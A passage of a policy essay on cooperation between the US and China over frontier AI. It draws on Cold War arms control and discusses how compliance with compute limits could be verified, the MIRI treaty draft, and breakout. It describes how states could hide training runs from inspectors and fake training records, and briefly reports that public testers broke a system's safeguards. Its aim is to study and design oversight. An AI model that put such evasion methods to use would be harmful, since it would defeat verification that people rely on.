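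The two navies agreed to meet every year to go over complaints. This arrangement came under strain in 1980, soon after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the *Harlan County*, which was observing a Soviet exercise. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting. A legal adviser pointed out that the Soviets could then say the United States had broken the agreement, and that the meeting existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish social events.

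Eleven other NATO countries signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The American and Russian navies were still meeting in June 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998, but it set up consultations rather than detailed rules of conduct, and it did not prevent the collision in 2001.

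### Locks for nuclear weapons

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, in effect coded locks for nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how a warhead worked. The Americans could not check whether the Soviets installed the locks, but they had little need to, since they were safer if the Soviets did and lost little if they didn't.

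The United States has not always been willing to share nuclear safety technology with other nuclear powers. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He finds that what a state can share depends not only on whether it wants a rival's weapons to be safe, but also on how complex the technology is and whether the two countries' scientists trust each other.

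Once a rival's engineers know that a simple coded lock is practical, they can design their own. Later locks were much more closely integrated with the warhead, so that tampering with one would disable the weapon. To fit such a lock, engineers need to understand the particular warhead. They also need skills that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working with experts. To share this kind of lock, the two sides' specialists would have to talk at length about how their weapons work. The country giving help might reveal its own designs, while the country receiving it might expose a weakness, or might fear that the helper had left itself a way to disable the weapons.

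American and Russian weapons scientists built enough trust in the 1990s to work together on securing Russia's nuclear material, but Chinese and American scientists had less time to do so. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that both countries wanted to cooperate after the political opening of the early 1970s, China because it had started late and was eager to learn. Contacts between their weapons laboratories began in the 1990s but collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two governments later opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries still met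 at the centre in July.

Ding's finding suggests that American developers could describe a test for dangerous behaviour to Chinese developers much as the Americans once described a simple lock to the Soviets. Helping the Chinese developers build a safeguard into their best model would be more like sharing a later, more complex lock, because the Americans might need to know how the model had been trained. Work on making military AI more reliable could also help a rival put it into service sooner, warns CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That risk hardly arose with locks, which did not make Soviet missiles any better.

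### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 because germs were unreliable on a battlefield, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other peaceful uses. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

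The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

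An anthrax accident killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but its cause remained in dispute for more than a decade. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the experts who at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed. Meselson and colleagues then investigated in the city and showed, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

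Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before emigrating to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections therefore hid the Soviet programme and also let Soviet scientists believe in an American one that did not exist. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft. American officials said it would put companies' secrets and defensive research at risk without catching cheats.

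*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) nevertheless counts the convention among the successful bans, partly because it is simple and has no exceptions for particular uses. The convention may well have discouraged smaller states, as Brundage thinks, even though it did not restrain the rival that mattered most to Washington.

### What the successes had in common

| | Recent scare | Rough parity | Narrow scope | Checks that reveal few secrets | Little to gain by cheating | Result |
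|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | No | No | Never adopted |
| Hotline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Incidents at sea | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Simple nuclear locks | Partly | No | Yes | None needed | Yes | Shared |
| Biological weapons ban | No | Yes | Partly | No checks | Not in Soviet eyes | Soviet Union cheated |

A scare can overcome bureaucratic objections, as it did with the hotline, but it was not enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted. The smaller measures did not require parity, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union when they agreed to the hotline in 1963. Parity matters more when states limit what they may build. In 1946 the United States saw little reason to give up its advantage, and the Soviet Union would not agree to stay behind.

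The last two conditions fit the results best, but five well-known cases cannot prove a rule, and the easy agreements may have lasted because they required so little. Small agreements would be more encouraging if they led to larger ones. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the hotline "limited but practical" and hoped that broader measures would follow. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, but they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

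Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check a hidden weapon without seeing too much of it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. AI has no equivalent yet because experts do not agree on a measurement that would show whether a model is dangerous.

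States are most tempted to break an agreement when it forbids something valuable. Lamberth and Scharre note that the world has widely condemned chemical weapons while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute the difference to nuclear weapons being much more useful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon, for example, could give up biological weapons because he kept nuclear ones. A strict limit on frontier AI would therefore be close to unprecedented, but a hotline or a shared test would not.

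### Arms control came after deterrence

Fujimoto and Benz describe nuclear arms control as a product of deterrence. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States tried to preserve its lead by building more weapons. As the Soviet Union caught up, both sides came to rely on mutual vulnerability. They still looked for advantages, for example by putting several warheads on one missile and building missile defences. These efforts made deterrence less stable, and the major treaties tried to remove or limit the weapons responsible.

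The 1972 treaty on missile defences is the clearest example of rivals cooperating on safety. It made deterrence safer by keeping each side open to retaliation, and it would have made little sense without deterrence. Such limits can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

If AI follows the same course, governments may refuse strict limits until they feel secure without a lead. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage could supply some of that security. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much to a state's power once it can be sure of retaliating, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. A state with enough submarines therefore loses little by accepting a limit on warheads, but it might give up more every year under a limit on AI.

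The United States and China still have nuclear weapons, though. If Fearon is right that AI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, either could fall somewhat behind in AI without risking its survival, and limits would be easier to accept than this history suggests. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and favour starting with confidence-building measures. The hotline and the shared locks also came well before the main treaties.

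### How far the comparison holds for AI

In all five cases, governments owned or controlled most of what they were negotiating over. The Soviet admiral who signed the naval agreement commanded the ships it covered. An American president who made a promise about frontier AI would need private companies to carry it out, and might need Congress to compel them.

A second difficulty is that AI also has civilian uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to an agreement among nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. Those states did try to restrict particular uses of new technology, with mixed results. Before the First World War they outlawed poison gas in projectiles, but the Germans got around the rule at Ypres by releasing gas from canisters. The negotiators of a ban on blinding lasers avoided such a loophole by defining the weapon by its purpose. The Biological Weapons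 Convention does the same, which helps it keep up with new science but makes violations hard to prove. Violations of a rule about an AI model's purpose would also be hard to prove.

Software can also change much faster than a missile. An inspector who counted missile silos could be fairly sure they would still be there next month, whereas a developer could install a different version of a model as soon as the inspector left. Someone who stole a bomb design still needed uranium and factories, but a stolen model is ready to use on suitable chips.

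AI capability is also hard to observe. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that navies could agree on how robot ships should behave near other vessels, whatever software the ships used, much as they did for crewed ships in 1972. That would not work for AI inside a nuclear command system, where outsiders cannot watch it. In this respect AI is less like warships than like biological weapons, which the Soviet Union developed secretly for two decades after agreeing to ban them. For now, though, frontier AI needs large data centres, which are much easier to find than a secret laboratory.

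GCSP offers civil aviation and disease surveillance as models for AI, and both suggest that states can cooperate despite these differences. Private companies build and fly most airliners, and almost every country uses them, yet governments have agreed on detailed safety rules. China has also adopted high standards despite its rivalry with other states. Schmidt Sciences, which funds some of Ding's work, quotes him as saying that China has achieved "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. But the comparison with AI has limits, partly because a plane crash is hard to hide. The Soviet Union also joined the international aviation organisation only in 1970, 26 years after other countries had agreed to create it, so aviation is better evidence that allies can begin without a rival than that rivals can begin together.

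Disease surveillance differs from aviation safety because a virus copies itself and outsiders may not notice an outbreak until it has spread. After China concealed the first months of the SARS epidemic, governments agreed in 2005 to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. Even so, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor in January 2020 for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Scientists were more open than officials. On 11 January, a team in Shanghai released the virus's genome through a colleague in Australia without official permission, which allowed laboratories abroad to begin designing tests and vaccines.

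## What rivals could share and verify

The Shanghai scientists who released the virus's genome helped laboratories everywhere and gave no country a strategic advantage. Much AI safety research is riskier to share, because a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and a test for dangerous knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. Rivals therefore need to know which kinds of work they can safely share. If they also want to limit what they build, they need ways to check each other's compliance.

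### Which safety work is safe to share

Bucknall and colleagues judge possible areas of cooperation by four risks. Joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid. And it could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They rate four areas as follows:

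| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Tests of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

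*Protocols* are written procedures and standards. Two governments might agree on what counts as an AI incident and who must be told about it, or on how well a developer should guard its models against theft. They would mostly write down what both already know, without having to describe their own defences. The main danger is political, because states and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own products.

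*Verification methods* are ways of checking claims, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used. Research on them need not improve anyone's AI, and rivals can decide in advance how much a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still hide a flaw in a jointly designed device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

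*Tests of models* can be risky to share. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to learn how to get its best performance, and the techniques they find can also make models more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction in. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also requires expert knowledge of such weapons, and it could help someone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

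This is a problem for the exchange of test methods that the United States and China are planning, because their official concerns overlap most on hacking and terrorism, where tests reveal the most. They could avoid part of the problem by sharing the software that runs the tests and their research on what makes a test reliable, while each wrote its own secret questions.

*Infrastructure* means the computers and software that safety researchers use. A partner could use shared chips for military work or tamper with shared systems, although misuse would be easier to notice on a computer that both sides ran. Sharing software for running tests is much less risky. Britain and Singapore have each built such software, and an international network of safety institutes has used both.

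These ratings are judgments, and they cover only the risks of cooperating. Protocols are rated low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. A good test for biological weapons knowledge is riskier to share than an agreed definition of an incident, but it might save more lives. The ranking is therefore a better guide to where governments should start than to which exchanges are most valuable.

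Official caution also has a limited effect, because American and Chinese scientists already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position.

### Whether safer AI makes a more dangerous rival

CSET's warning about helping a rival field military AI sooner applies even to methods that do not make the AI more intelligent. Commanders have reason to hold back a weapon that may fail or hit the wrong target, and making it more reliable removes that reason. CSET still favours limited cooperation.

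CSET argues that armed forces may not hold back for long. Military leaders' enthusiasm for AI has sometimes outpaced their understanding of its risks, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. CSET gives the example of Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead and operate by itself. If one strayed into another country's waters, it could start a crisis that Russia did not want. Russia's rivals would be safer if the drone could reliably track its position.

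Whether it is wise to help a rival therefore depends partly on what the rival would do without help. Help leads to fewer accidents if the rival would field an unreliable weapon anyway, but if the rival would otherwise wait until the weapon worked, help lets the rival field it sooner. Stafford and colleagues' model of a race gave much the same result.

The risk of sharing a safety method also depends on what the method does. Software that shuts down a drone when it loses contact mainly prevents accidents, whereas software that helps the drone recognise a ship in fog also helps it sink the ship. CSET suggests exploring failsafes and programs that supervise other programs. It would start with common definitions and small exchanges to test whether the other side reciprocates.

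The distinction is harder to draw for frontier models, because a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer for the public and more useful to an intelligence service. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and sharing a method that a rival would soon have worked out anyway gives that rival little military help.

### What an inspector could check

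A government that gives away a safety method does not need to know whether its rival uses it. A government that accepts a limit on its own AI does need to know whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how it could find out. They consider only large projects, which use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they assume that each side declares its chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

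- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- The declared work obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of secret data centres, it would build a secret data centre, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would be 30%.

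*Chip stocks.* Inspectors could track chips from the factory to their destruction by visiting a random sample to confirm that they are where their owners say. Cameras and hard-to-fake identity numbers would help. Tracking would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold. Satellites can find many large data centres, but a determined state could hide one underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites.

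A chip draws more power when it is working hard. Inspectors could estimate how much power the declared work should have needed and compare that with readings from meters on the machines. A large gap would suggest hidden work. The estimate would always have a margin of error, so a small secret project could go undetected.

A developer could keep a record of each training run, including its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether they arrived at nearly the same model. If the developer had invented a tenth of the record, repeating 20 stretches would expose at least one false one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, at a small fraction of the cost of the whole run. This assumes that repeating a false stretch always exposes it, but a developer might be able to construct a false record that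 passes, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against that.

When testing a finished model, inspectors would want to keep their questions secret, and the developer would want to keep its model secret. They could run the test on a computer that the inspectors supply and guard, in a room whose exits the developer controls. The model and the questions would go in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would come out. Some chips can do a similar job with a security feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties combine secret data for one agreed purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

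Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six largely independent layers:

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Existing features are probably breakable, and owners might have to replace their chips |
| Taps on the links between chips | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
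| Sensors and repeated calculations | Inspectors repeat parts of the work and account for the power used | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems, and nobody has built the equipment at scale |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon, but depends on how well people lie |
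| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Already exists, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people are the ones governments could use now. Many people help build a frontier model, and any of them might reveal what they know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a state could give a secret project to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI does more of the work. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government, so Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors.

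Chips with built-in checks could eventually reveal the most, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security technology. If existing chips cannot be fixed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors avoid much of this problem because engineers can attach them to chips already in use and design them mainly for security.

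Several imperfect verification methods can work well in combination. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they have an 87.5% chance. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state that is good at controlling its employees is likely to be good at hiding its data centres too.

An agreement on how to make AI safer is easier to verify than an agreement on how much AI to build. A government that promised to test every released model for its ability to help terrorists would have to show that a particular model had passed a particular test, but not that the country had no secret data centres.

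Better checks would also help governments that never sign a treaty. If the United States could see what exported chips were doing, it could sell them to some buyers it now refuses.

### What audits can add

Inspectors who study chips and models may miss careless management. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that third-party auditors look at the whole company. The auditors would read private records, interview staff, and examine how the company protects its models and decides whether they are safe. They would also cover models that only employees use, which matters because unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

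Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026, when auditors still relied heavily on what a company chose to tell them. The researchers recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Neither of the top two levels was feasible when the researchers wrote the paper.

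The auditors that six American companies have agreed to hire may therefore reassure customers but not Beijing. A Chinese official would want to rule out deception, which auditors can't yet do, and would also suspect the American government of helping a company deceive them. Auditors from both countries could work together, but then a Chinese auditor would be reading an American company's private records.

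Audits also go out of date. A developer may change its model or the software around it within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions no longer apply. They would combine occasional deep reviews with constant automatic monitoring. Rival states would then have to accept permanent monitoring equipment, which is a much larger concession than an annual visit.

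### Why a fixed limit wears out

Inspectors can count calculations more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is, so most proposals limit the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and suppose that in practice it manages 40% of that. In a day it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

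A training run of 10²⁵ operations that lasts 100 days then needs

10²⁵ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 2,900 chips

Better algorithms steadily reduce that number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the same result will need about 320 chips in two years and 12 in five:

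| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 960 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 12 |

Suppose two governments agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations because they think a more capable model would be too dangerous. After two years, a developer that stays just under the limit can build a model that would have taken nine times as many operations at the time of the agreement. To hold capability where it was, the governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations and keep lowering it.

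Each cut in the number of chips a training run needs would make the inspectors' job harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A run that needs 2,900 chips today would need close to 100 in about three years.

Even today, a state could hide a run of this size within inspectors' margin of error. If inspectors could account for the work of Huawei's data centre at Horinger only to within 10%, its operator could secretly use 8,100 of its 81,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times what the run needs. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is 100 times what the run needs.

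The largest projects are much easier to watch, since frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't keep a particular capability out of reach permanently. Governments could instead use it to monitor the frontier, so that they understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. A limit would then gain time, and its value would depend on how well governments used that time.

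Governments could gain more time by slowing the improvement of algorithms. If efficiency rose by half each year instead of tripling, the run in the example would still need about 1,300 chips after two years and 380 after five. But progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could use up a limit's safety margin almost at once.

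### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that restricts chips, training and research together. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people went on using the AI they already have. The draft sets these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
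- A run below 10²² operations needs no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. Its ceiling is lower than the computing used to train some models that were already public, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and to allow for improvements in algorithms. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could match R1 without exceeding the ceiling after about 15 months.

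To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility open to inspection. The owners would keep their property and could use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. In the worked example, however, 12 unmonitored chips are enough after five years to repeat, in 100 days, today's run of 10²⁵ operations, which now requires a large data centre.

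The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help developers evade the checks. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview them, and governments would protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto, and could add other members later. The head of its technical staff could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would have to join the agreement to own any large group of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but most countries do not recognise it as a state. It could promise to follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear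 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part because a narrower halt would not last. They estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. A state that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally action to disrupt its project.

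The draft sets no date for ending the restrictions. Governments might lift them once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry out any further development.

### A limit with a way out

In the milder agreement that Finke proposes, China and the members of NATO would raise the ceiling on computing in steps as the danger receded. The new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for these steps, and the conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

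Finke looks for conditions that track the real danger, leave governments free to change their minds, are easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four. It would be easy to check whether a year had passed without a serious AI accident, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident. A year without accidents from weaker models would also be little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

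A technical test can also give false assurance. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. Governments that had raised the ceiling because the system passed the first test would then have learned that its safeguards could be beaten.

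Improving algorithms are a bigger problem for this plan than for MIRI's, because Finke's limit covers only computing. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer that obeyed a fixed ceiling for five years could then build a model that would have taken 243 times as many operations at the start. The limit would in effect have become much looser well before the governments met to decide whether to relax it. Progress might be slower if researchers couldn't run large experiments, but it would have to be very much slower for the ceiling to remain as strict after five years. Governments could review the limit every few months, or restrict research as MIRI proposes.

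Finke's plan requires much less of governments than the MIRI draft, and they could end it if it failed, which makes it easier both to sign and to leave.

### How fast a state could break out

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement quickly enough to gain a lead before others can respond. Both proposals leave a country's chips intact, so breakout could be very fast. At the speeds in the worked example, the data centre at Horinger could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours and complete a run 100 times that size in five weeks. The United States has far more chips and could go faster.

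A state could also prepare before it broke out, by having a small secret team look for better algorithms without using many chips and expelling the inspectors only when the team had found one. If the discovery was as big an advance as the transformer, the same five weeks at Horinger would produce about seven times as much.

Under Finke's plan, a state could legally do something similar by giving four months' notice. Finke would leave out this right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could catch up. North Korea illustrates the risk of allowing withdrawal. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

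Scher and colleagues accept that breakout is a weakness of their draft. The draft relies on early detection and on putting chips in a few known places, where other countries could disable them if necessary. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might take a decade or more to build what it needed, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But people would lose the AI they already have, and governments would be even less likely to agree.

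That raises the same difficulties as MAIM, including the risk of an attack based on a mistaken report. A five-week sprint would leave very little time to check the report.

Electronic locks might be less dangerous than bombs. Engineers could design chips that work only while they receive regular permission codes. If each country held the codes for the other's chips, a state would have to defeat the locks before it could break out. But each country could also shut down much of the other's economy during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in which each country issues its own codes while the other watches. This would give warning of a breakout but wouldn't give either country the power to prevent it. Both arrangements need chips that their owners can't tamper with, and making them remains a major technical challenge.

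### Objections to a halt

The research ban is probably the hardest part of the MIRI draft to defend. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea and include this one only because they see no other way to stop algorithms from improving. Satellites can't detect ideas, and the number of people inspectors would need to interview might fall as AI takes over more of the research. A ban could also end the open publication that now lets each country follow the other's progress.

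Critics may also fear the power a halt would give governments. Officials would monitor researchers, decide who could run large AI systems and keep a register of every powerful group of chips. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be worse. That answer will persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it. Anyone who doubts either point would be accepting surveillance to prevent a tyranny that might never happen.

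Timing is another difficulty. The draft concentrates on training because it is meant to stop development before anyone builds a dangerous model. If a model that can automate AI research already exists when governments sign, they would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit new training. That would require far more intrusive inspections. Some models also now perform better when they use more computing on each answer, which a limit on training does not restrict. AI has advanced a great deal since November 2025, so a government that took up the draft today would probably need a stricter version.

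Others object that a halt of decades is longer than necessary, because AI might soon do much of the research on alignment and a pause of months could then be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the problem, or that people may not be able to trust its answers. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but they want governments to be able to continue for longer. However, if countries kept making chips during a long halt and the agreement then collapsed, developers could resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

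Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a useful intermediate goal, an "Off Switch". Countries would set up the monitoring, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI work, and decide later whether to halt it. They admit that the Off Switch would be difficult to build, would delay some of the benefits of AI if used, and is not a complete strategy. They also see a moderate risk that it would help entrench a harmful regime.

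An Off Switch would suit rivals that disagree about the danger, since a government can want the ability to stop without believing it will ever need to. Companies could keep competing while engineers installed and tested the equipment. The main drawback would be telling a rival where the chips are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Washington and Beijing could start with a trial at one data centre in each country, using the sensors that Baker and colleagues describe, and invite each other's experts to try to cheat.

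## What governments have agreed since 2023

Since 2023, the United States and China have endorsed some general declarations, held a few official talks about AI, and promised each other a direct line for reporting accidents. Neither has accepted a legal limit on frontier AI, and they have not agreed to open any data centres to each other's experts. The press can report a signed text, a remark to a television reporter, or a change in what officials do as the same kind of deal, so it helps to distinguish them.

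### Declarations and talks before 2026

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to study the risks together, but they set no rules. Most of the practical results came from Britain, which set up what is now the AI Security Institute and commissioned an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio.

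Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is narrow and nobody can verify it, but both governments published it in nearly the same words.

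At the later summits, either the United States or China usually did not join the joint statement. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit a year later focused more on spreading the benefits of AI than on safety. A separate series of conferences on military AI produced a blueprint in 2024, which the United States endorsed and China did not. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a new text in Spain, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

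The United Nations has gone furthest in building institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a regular dialogue among governments. Both cover only civilian AI. The panel could give American and Chinese negotiators a shared description of the risks, but the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing its members. China had proposed its own world AI organisation in July 2025. One of the two main powers will therefore be suspicious of any global body from the start, which is a reason for them to deal with each other directly.

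### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. American and Chinese specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were less sure, and the project's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as "uncertain".

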